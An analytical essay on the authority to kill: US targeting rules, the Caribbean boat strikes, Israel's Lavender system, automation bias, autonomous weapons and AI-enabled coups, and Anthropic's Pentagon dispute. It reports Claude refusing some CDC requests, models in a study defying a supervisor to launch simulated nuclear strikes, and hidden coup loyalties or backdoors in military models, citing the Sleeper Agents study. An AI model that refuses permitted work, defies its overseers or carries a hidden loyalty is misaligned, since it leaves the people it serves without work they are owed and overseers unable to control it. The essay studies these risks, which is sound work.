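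| Rules | Who approved a named target | When the president had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | The agency head, if every department agreed | Disagreement, or an American target |
| Trump, 2017, restored in 2025 | Whoever the campaign's operating principles named | A group not yet approved for strikes, and other cases that remain secret |
| Biden, 2022 | The president | Every named target |

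An official told Air Force Times (2025) that military leaders thought White House involvement under Biden was excessive and made them too slow to hit targets who might soon move. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom and broadened the range of people they could target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*.

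Speed is a good reason to let a commander choose when to fire, but a weaker reason to let the commander choose whom to kill. Biden's rules, set out in the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, separated the two decisions. The president's approval of a name normally lasted until the next annual review, and agencies could strike during that time without asking again. Waiting for approval was more of a problem when a commander found someone who was not on the list. The rules had a faster procedure for emergencies, but it still went through the president.

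Letting more commanders approve targets is also a form of independent authority, and it raises the risk of a mistaken killing.

### The boat strikes

Since September 2025 the American military has been killing people on boats that it says carry drugs. A strike in the Caribbean on 30 November 2026 killed six people. It was the 73rd strike the military has disclosed, and the Associated Press counts at least 246 deaths in total, according to Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026). The military did not name the dead or release evidence of drugs.

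Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026), a federal judge's ruling in a lawsuit over the legal memo behind the strikes, describes how they began. On 25 July 2025 Trump authorised force against criminal groups the government had designated as terrorists. On 5 August Hegseth ordered the strikes, reportedly without requiring the military to identify anyone on board. The first strike was on 2 September, and the Justice Department issued its memo on the campaign's legal authority three days later. Government lawyers may have given their advice earlier, since officials told The Intercept (2025) that the department had produced an opinion that summer.

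The government argues that the cartels are organised armed groups at war with the United States, that trafficking drugs which kill Americans amounts to an armed attack, and that the strikes are self-defence. On this view, the people on the boats are combatants, whom soldiers may kill without a trial. The Intercept's sources said that the memo also treats the drugs as lawful targets because their sale pays for the cartels' war. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has also argued that seizing boats did not stop the trade and that blowing them up will.

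Most international lawyers outside the administration reject this argument, according to *The U.S. Military Targets and Destroys Alleged Narcotics Trafficking Vessels* (2026), a case report published for the American Society of International Law. An armed conflict with a group requires prolonged, intense violence by an organised force. Selling drugs is a crime but does not count as such violence, however many people the drugs kill. Calling a group terrorist does not make it lawful to kill its members. Even in an armed conflict, soldiers may target civilians only while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting. In another memo, on the capture of Venezuela's president, the Justice Department counted "assisting in war-sustaining activities" as taking a direct part, which could make a target of a civilian who carries goods that earn money for an armed group. Just Security's *The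 OLC Maduro Memorandum* disputes that reading.

The critics have the better argument. The administration has told Congress both that the country is in an armed conflict with the cartels and that the strikes do not amount to "hostilities", the term used in the law limiting how long a president may fight without Congress's approval. The practical argument for the strikes is also weak. According to the case report, most fentanyl, the main cause of American overdose deaths, comes over the Mexican border. Boats in the Caribbean mostly carry cocaine bound for Europe.

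But the executive can strike without persuading its critics. The president decides that a war exists and who the enemy is, officials under him judge the evidence, and his officers do the killing. He is a judge in his own case, much as Locke feared. Government lawyers cannot easily correct him, because a February 2025 order makes his and the attorney general's legal opinions binding on every executive branch employee. Lawyers who questioned the strikes were reportedly "steamrolled or sidestepped".

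The standard of evidence seems low too. Pentagon officials told Congress that they needed only to show that a person was connected to a designated group, even if that person was "three hops away from a known member". Senator Tim Kaine says that in briefings to Congress officials did not list drugs on board as a criterion for choosing a target, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo*.

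In October 2025 the United States struck a semi-submersible vessel and sent the two survivors home to Colombia and Ecuador. Ecuador released its citizen because prosecutors had no report of a crime. He may still have been a smuggler, since much of the evidence probably sank. But Ecuador could not justify holding him on the evidence it had, although the United States had considered its own evidence good enough to kill him.

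There was also no great hurry. A smuggler's boat may be at sea for many hours, and the Coast Guard still stops such boats, seizes the drugs and detains the crews.

### Asking a judge first

After Awlaki's death, several senators suggested that a court review the government's targets. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Angus King raised the idea in February 2013. Their model was the secret court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents. An official who wanted to kill someone would have to show a judge evidence that the person met the legal standard, and the judge could say no. Federal judges hold office for life, so the president could not dismiss one who refused.

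The objection that a court would be too slow is the easiest to answer. A judge could review a name when officials proposed it, as the departments did under Obama's rules, and leave the timing of the strike to the military. In Awlaki's case, the judge would have had more than a year. If an attack were imminent, the law could let the government act first and explain itself to the judge afterwards.

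Judges regularly read classified material in private, so secrecy is not a decisive objection either. Engelmayer has already received the boat-strike memo that way. But courts can move slowly when the government resists. In his case, civil liberties groups asked for the memo in October 2025. In September 2026 Engelmayer found that the military was using it as "working law" and rejected two of the government's reasons for withholding it. In December he was still considering a third, that the memo was confidential advice to the president, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*.

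Some judges have doubted that courts are competent to rule on individual killings. In 2010 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by Awlaki's father, partly because he thought courts could not assess such a threat, though he called it unsettling that no court could review the decision to kill Awlaki. James Robertson, a retired judge who had served on the surveillance court, argued in 2013 that judges settle disputes between two sides and should not approve death warrants. The target would have no lawyer present. The surveillance court also hears only the government, and it has approved more than 99% of the applications it has ruled on, though it often requires changes first. A killing court that worked the same way might make bad decisions seem legitimate.

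A security-cleared lawyer arguing on the target's behalf would partly answer Robertson's objection. Neal Katyal, a former senior Justice Department lawyer, proposed having a panel inside the executive branch review targets, with lawyers arguing both sides. The panel would avoid the constitutional problem of judges directing military force, but its members would work for the president whose targets they reviewed.

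Courts can also review killings afterwards. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the army could target civilians who took part in hostilities, but only on strong evidence and when arrest was not practical. It also required an independent investigation after each strike. Such review does not delay a strike and gives judges the facts of a real case, but it cannot save the victim. The families of two Trinidadian men killed in October 2025 have sued the American government for wrongful death, according to Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026).

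A review court could not review the killing of someone whom officials never proposed as a target. Two weeks after Awlaki's death, another strike killed his 16-year-old son, also an American, whom the government said it had not specifically targeted. The court would have been more useful before the boat strikes began, because someone outside the executive would have had to decide whether there was a war.

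### Lavender

Reviewing names one at a time works only if the list is short enough. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *‘Lavender’*, for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the Israeli army had used an AI system of that name to produce targets in Gaza. His sources were six intelligence officers who had served in the war.

By their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It compared each person's data with that of known militants, using signs such as frequent changes of phone. Commanders chose the score above which a person became a target, and lowering it produced more names. At its peak the list had about 37,000 names. Early in the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas or another armed group, and the army then approved the list for general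 use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, and that he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers could also risk killing 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant.

If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would have caught very few of them, because most people who resemble a militant in the data are men. Some had the same name as a militant or were using a phone that once belonged to one. The 90% figure may also be too high. One source said the developers had trained the system partly on data from employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

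The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. In both accounts a human approved the target, but the accounts differ on how much that person did.

Later reporting supported parts of Abraham's account. The Guardian found a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described using machine learning to find unknown militants from data about known ones. This is hard to reconcile with the army's denial, though the officer also said that people made the final decisions. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged changing its rules but said they were lawful. The figures of 37,000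 names, 90% and 20 seconds still come only from anonymous officers, and the army does not appear to have published any audit that could confirm or refute them.

If those officers are right, a human approved every strike they described, but the system and the people who set its threshold had made most of the decision. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 names are wrong, and that a careful reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the files they read. The reviewer would leave 20 wrong names after reading every file, but 92 after reading one file in ten and signing the rest unread. In both cases, the records would show a human signature beside every name.

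### Why people defer to machines

Automation bias was well known long before Lavender. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, students using it noticed the problem 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although their instruments showed that it was wrong.

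In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that pairs made these mistakes as often as people working alone, perhaps because both members of a pair relied on the same machine.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system that the researchers described as either more or less competent, and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most.

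A short course on AI might therefore make officers overconfident, but the experiment cannot establish this, because Horowitz and Kahn randomly assigned the advice but not people's knowledge of AI, and people who know more about AI may differ in other ways. The participants were civilians with no lives at stake. But trained soldiers have made the same kind of mistake. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the battery's computer classified the jet as an enemy missile. A British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

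### Conditions for a real review

A reviewer needs enough time to judge whether the machine is wrong. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the review would take 18,500 hours, or about 46 working days for a team of 50. An army at war might find that slow, but it could start with the most dangerous people. Tracking junior militants to their homes, as Abraham's sources described, is also much less urgent than responding to an aircraft closing on a missile battery.

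The reviewer also needs information that did not come from the machine. In August 2021 an American drone crew in Kabul followed an aid worker's car for about eight hours, believing he was preparing a bombing, and then killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. They had time, but they took everything he did as confirming their suspicion. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias, among other failures, and recommended a separate team to challenge these judgements before a strike. An equivalent for a list like Lavender's would be an analyst who sees the raw intelligence before the score.

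Reviewers must be able to refuse to approve a strike without being punished. One of Abraham's sources described constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets, and an officer in that position may learn to approve quickly. In the United States, Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in early 2025. Admiral Alvin Holsey, whose command carried out the boat strikes, resigned that October, a year into the job. Anonymous officials said he had raised concerns about the strikes, but the Pentagon denied that he had. Whatever his reasons, other officers may have concluded that objecting would end their careers.

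Holding reviewers responsible can help if they are judged on accuracy. In another of Skitka's experiments, participants who had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. An army that counts approved targets gives its reviewers an incentive to approve more of them, even at the expense of accuracy.

Armies could test whether their reviewers are paying attention by secretly mixing in files on people already known to be harmless, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans. If reviewers approve most of those files, their approval offers little protection. But this would test only whether reviewers apply the rules correctly, and the rules themselves may be wrong. A careful officer could spend an hour on a boat's crew, find that one man is three connections removed from a cartel member, and approve the strike because the rules allow it, even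 though they never should have.

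## Autonomous forces and the loss of soldiers' power to refuse

Soldiers who refuse orders in large numbers can bring down a government. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that a tyrant might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". Rulers still need many soldiers and officials to cooperate if they want to use force, especially against their own people, but autonomous weapons could end that dependence.

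### Moscow in 1991 and Beijing in 1989

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home, and the next day they sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the resistance from the Russian parliament building, and large crowds gathered to protect him. The plotters planned for Alpha Group, an elite KGB unit trained for such assaults, to lead the storming of the building on the night of 20 August. Its officers thought they could take the building, but only by killing many civilians, and they refused. Army commanders assigned to support them also held back. The next day the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city, and the coup collapsed.

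In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, refused an order to lead his troops against demonstrators in Beijing. The army removed him, and a court martial later sent him to prison for five years. Enough soldiers obeyed for the assault to go ahead without him. His own troops joined it on the night of 3 June under other officers, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. China's leaders had brought in units from several regions, so they did not depend on any one commander.

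Xu's refusal failed because his superiors had two weeks to replace him, whereas the Moscow plotters had one night and few other units capable of the assault. Refusal is therefore an unreliable check, but it gets stronger as a plan needs more people in less time. Suppose a seizure of power needs 20 commanders, and each would obey with a probability of 70%, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is

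0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.08%.

If copies of one AI model controlled all 20 units, they would probably make the same choice, so the chance would be close to 70%. Real commanders are not fully independent, because they watch one another and many join whichever side seems to be winning. But a plotter still has to win them over separately, and any of them may give the plan away. Someone who controlled the model's training could also raise the 70% to nearly 100%.

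### How a few people could seize power with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (April 2025) that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy. They expect that once AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, governments will want to use them because they are cheaper and faster, and because losing a robot is better than losing a soldier. Each replacement also removes a person who might refuse an order, resign or warn a journalist.

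Autonomous systems that replace soldiers might be loyal to one person. A head of state could demand that military AI obey the commander in chief without question and present this as ordinary discipline. Coup plotters would not need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out.

Developers could also build in a hidden loyalty. A senior person at an AI company might train a model to behave lawfully in every test but serve that person once an army had deployed it. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) provides some evidence that hidden behaviour of this kind is technically possible. Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024, and standard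 safety training did not remove the behaviour. But a date is a much simpler trigger than a political opportunity, which a model loyal to a plotter would have to recognise without revealing itself earlier.

A few executives or officials might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design. They could use it to gain power gradually, long before anyone had a robot army. A lead of several months might be enough if the AI was also speeding up AI research.

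Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards against each danger, but all of them have weaknesses.

| Danger | Proposed safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI loyal to one leader | Rules that it must follow the law and refuse to help with a coup | The leader may control how officials interpret the law |
| Hidden loyalties | Audits of models and better security at AI companies | Auditors have no reliable test |
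| Exclusive access | Several parties share the best systems, and outsiders oversee their use | More people could misuse or steal them |
| One supplier for critical systems | Governments buy from several independent developers | Different models may still make the same mistakes |

Sharing access to AI gives each party independent authority to use it, so sharing seems better suited to AI that can help defend institutions than to AI that can design weapons.

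Auditing is the hardest of these safeguards to carry out. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, inspectors under a Cold War treaty could measure neutrons to tell apart two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers who study the internal workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

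### What an automated army would still need

Robots need fuel, ammunition, spare parts and working communications, and the people who provide these could stop. In March 1920, troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp head of the German government. Workers went on a general strike, many officials ignored his orders, and he gave up within days. A ruler with an automated army might control the streets but still be unable to run the country.

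This objection is stronger for the case of a long dictatorship than for a massacre. Drones that are already fueled and armed could kill a great many people before a workers' strike had any effect, and that threat might persuade the strikers to return to work. AI may also replace many of these workers later.

Plotters would face rival agencies too. Most countries have several armed services, police forces and intelligence agencies, and some rulers keep them separate so that none can stage a coup alone. Buying AI from several suppliers would strengthen this protection. Having rival agencies would help least against a head of state who already commands them all, or against a hidden loyalty in a model that they all use.

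Machines might also follow the law more reliably than frightened soldiers. On 4 May 1970, Ohio National Guard soldiers fired into a crowd of students at Kent State University for about 13 seconds and killed four. Some said they had feared for their lives. Ronald Arkin argues that robots in battle could hold their fire because they have no lives to protect, and a robot at Kent State might have done the same. But the officers outside the Russian parliament refused to attack partly because they dreaded the bloodshed. Removing emotion could prevent some killings that nobody ordered, but it would also remove one of the reasons soldiers refuse orders to kill.

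Together, these objections suggest that an automated coup would be hard to carry out while armies still rely heavily on people, but none of them defeats the argument. The danger grows as governments automate more of their forces, and a government that waits to act until the risk is obvious may have already removed the people who could have refused.

### Should a military AI be able to refuse?

If an AI system takes over a soldier's job but not the duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, the army loses a legal safeguard even if the system never malfunctions.

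Giving the system the same duty is hard because it may refuse when it shouldn't. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic, which develops Claude, then worked with the government to fix the problem. A similar refusal during a missile attack could lead to deaths.

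Even a low error rate could make refusals useless. Suppose one order in 10,000 is clearly unlawful, and a model refuses 95% of those but also 1% of the lawful ones. Out of a million orders, it would rightly refuse 95 and wrongly refuse about 10,000. Commanders would soon ignore the refusals or demand a model that never refuses.

Designers could reduce the problem by programming machines to refuse only a few extreme orders, such as firing on unarmed demonstrators or arresting members of the legislature. A modern democracy's army should almost never receive a lawful order resembling these, so the machines might wrongly refuse orders much less often. An enemy could still exploit the rule by hiding among civilians, and a ruler could describe the demonstrators as armed rebels. A soldier in the street could see that this was false, but a machine might have only the ruler's description.

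A system that always obeys is as dangerous as the person who controls it. It might serve a decent government for decades and then carry out every order of a bad one. A system that decides for itself might stop a bad government, but it could also misjudge which government is bad, and nobody could overrule it. In a 2025 study, models launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's commands, so disobedience did not make them safer.

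The two dangers can also arise together. One comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that a person who used AI to seize power would have to trust the AI with that power and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI had aims of its own, it might end up in charge.

The best compromise is probably a system that can decline an order but cannot act to prevent others from carrying it out. It would stop, record the order and refer it to a human, and it would never resist being switched off. That human must not be the person who gave the order, who could otherwise overrule the refusal. A machine's ability to refuse would therefore be useful only with joint consent, where a second person must agree before a refused order is carried out.

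### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to act as a check itself. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024 under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The table draws mainly on the California court's order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

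| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon asks to use Claude "for all lawful uses"; Anthropic drops most of its limits but keeps these two |
| 9 January 2026 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree |
| 26 February | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refuses |
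| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth bars military contractors from doing business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| 27 August | The California court rejects one designation and blocks the wider bans |
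| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the other designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

A supply chain risk is normally a company that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. No American company had publicly received the label under the procurement law at issue in the California case, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

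Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, given the harm a mistake could cause. It also said that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, any of whom could have leaked information or ignored what they saw. A government that could watch its critics with software would need far fewer people. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

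The government's case was mainly about who should decide. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations, and Trump wrote that the decision belonged to the commander in chief. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company might disable or alter its model during a war.

The government had weak grounds for fearing sabotage by Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin found in the California order that once the military had a Claude model, Anthropic could not see how it was used, change it or shut it down. The government had also threatened to declare the company essential to national security, and on 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin concluded that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising the government.

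The government has a better argument about reliability. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Washington court held that the second law does not require hostile intent, and that the risk of the model failing to cooperate during an operation was enough. The majority found this worry reasonable, citing the refusals at the health agency and a report that Anthropic had questioned one military operation. Lin had noted that Amodei later told the Pentagon the company did not object to Claude's use in that operation. The dissenting judge thought the second law required malicious intent as well.

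Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon contracts for now. On 18 November the government urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, arguing that it raises no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

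Two days after the government's filing, Michael said Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk because it would not allow battlefield management or weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those limits are broader than the two Lin described as the remaining disagreement.

### What entitles a company to say no

A company may choose what to sell, as a person may turn down a job, and it knows better than most customers how its product fails. These are good reasons for Anthropic to refuse to supply Claude for some purposes, but they don't give it authority over a military operation, because voters didn't choose its executives, who profit from some uses of AI. AFPI, a conservative policy group that supported the government in court, argues that a company cannot become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

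For the most part, Anthropic did not ask for such a veto. Its limits covered whole categories of use, and it could enforce them only as contract terms. But according to Michael, its leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them during an operation to get an exception to one of the limits. If he is right, some uses of force would have required the company's consent. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

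The word "lawful" in the Pentagon's clause leaves open who decides what is lawful. The president's and the attorney general's legal opinions already bind the executive branch. If a government wanted to use AI against its own citizens, its lawyers might well call that lawful, and a supplier that had agreed to the clause would have no obvious grounds to object.

A supplier is also a weak check because, like a minister whom a president can dismiss, it can be replaced. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns. A company could become a stronger check by keeping the power to monitor military AI and switch it off, but then its executives would have the kind of hidden control that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. Anthropic could not interfere with its deployed models, which made it a weaker check but also reduced that risk.

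The punishment still matters, even if the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that companies would avoid adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could get them blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also supported Anthropic, but it argues in Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that people should not have to rely on private companies to protect them from surveillance, and it wants Congress to set the limits. That would be better, because legislators answer to voters and a law would bind every supplier.

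### The rules on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could do this by setting where and for how long a weapon may search for targets, then letting it select them. The directive therefore doesn't require a human to approve each attack, though many people think it does. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some defensive weapons are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case.

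People also disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Tan (2026) says in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed this disagreement.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine is moving towards less human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a version approved in April 2026 foresees AI starting an action while a human monitors it, which would put the human "on the loop" instead of "in the loop". The doctrine also says that faster wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements could be true, because the official was describing current practice rather than the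 future the doctrine foresees.

On 30 September Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the Pentagon's drone efforts. An internal memo of 30 November sets a target for it to start work by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single command might make autonomous weapons easier to test and supervise. It could also weaken the protection that rival services offer, because one chain of command would control machines that several now control separately.

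Congress has not set comparable limits. In *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, Getto (2026) points to Senator Elissa Slotkin's proposal for oversight of military AI. Getto suggests that any such law should require a human in the loop for lethal force, explanations that a commander can understand, records that outsiders can audit, and access to the workings of models used in classified operations. The law would also keep AI out of nuclear command. The requirement for explanations may be the hardest to meet, because a model can produce a convincing explanation that is not the real cause of its recommendation.

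International rules for autonomous weapons are further away. Governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing them only on 21 November 2026.

Neither the directive nor the new doctrine requires more than one human to authorise an attack, and Getto's proposals would not either. The Geneva talks have yet to produce any rules. Under the directive, three officials must agree before the Pentagon develops most autonomous weapons, but one commander can then send them to kill.

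A rule could require two people to activate a fast weapon, which is when a person sets the area, the duration and the kinds of target. This would cause less delay than requiring two people to approve every shot, which would defeat much of the purpose of such a weapon. For use inside the country, the second person could be a judge or a state governor, whom the president cannot dismiss.
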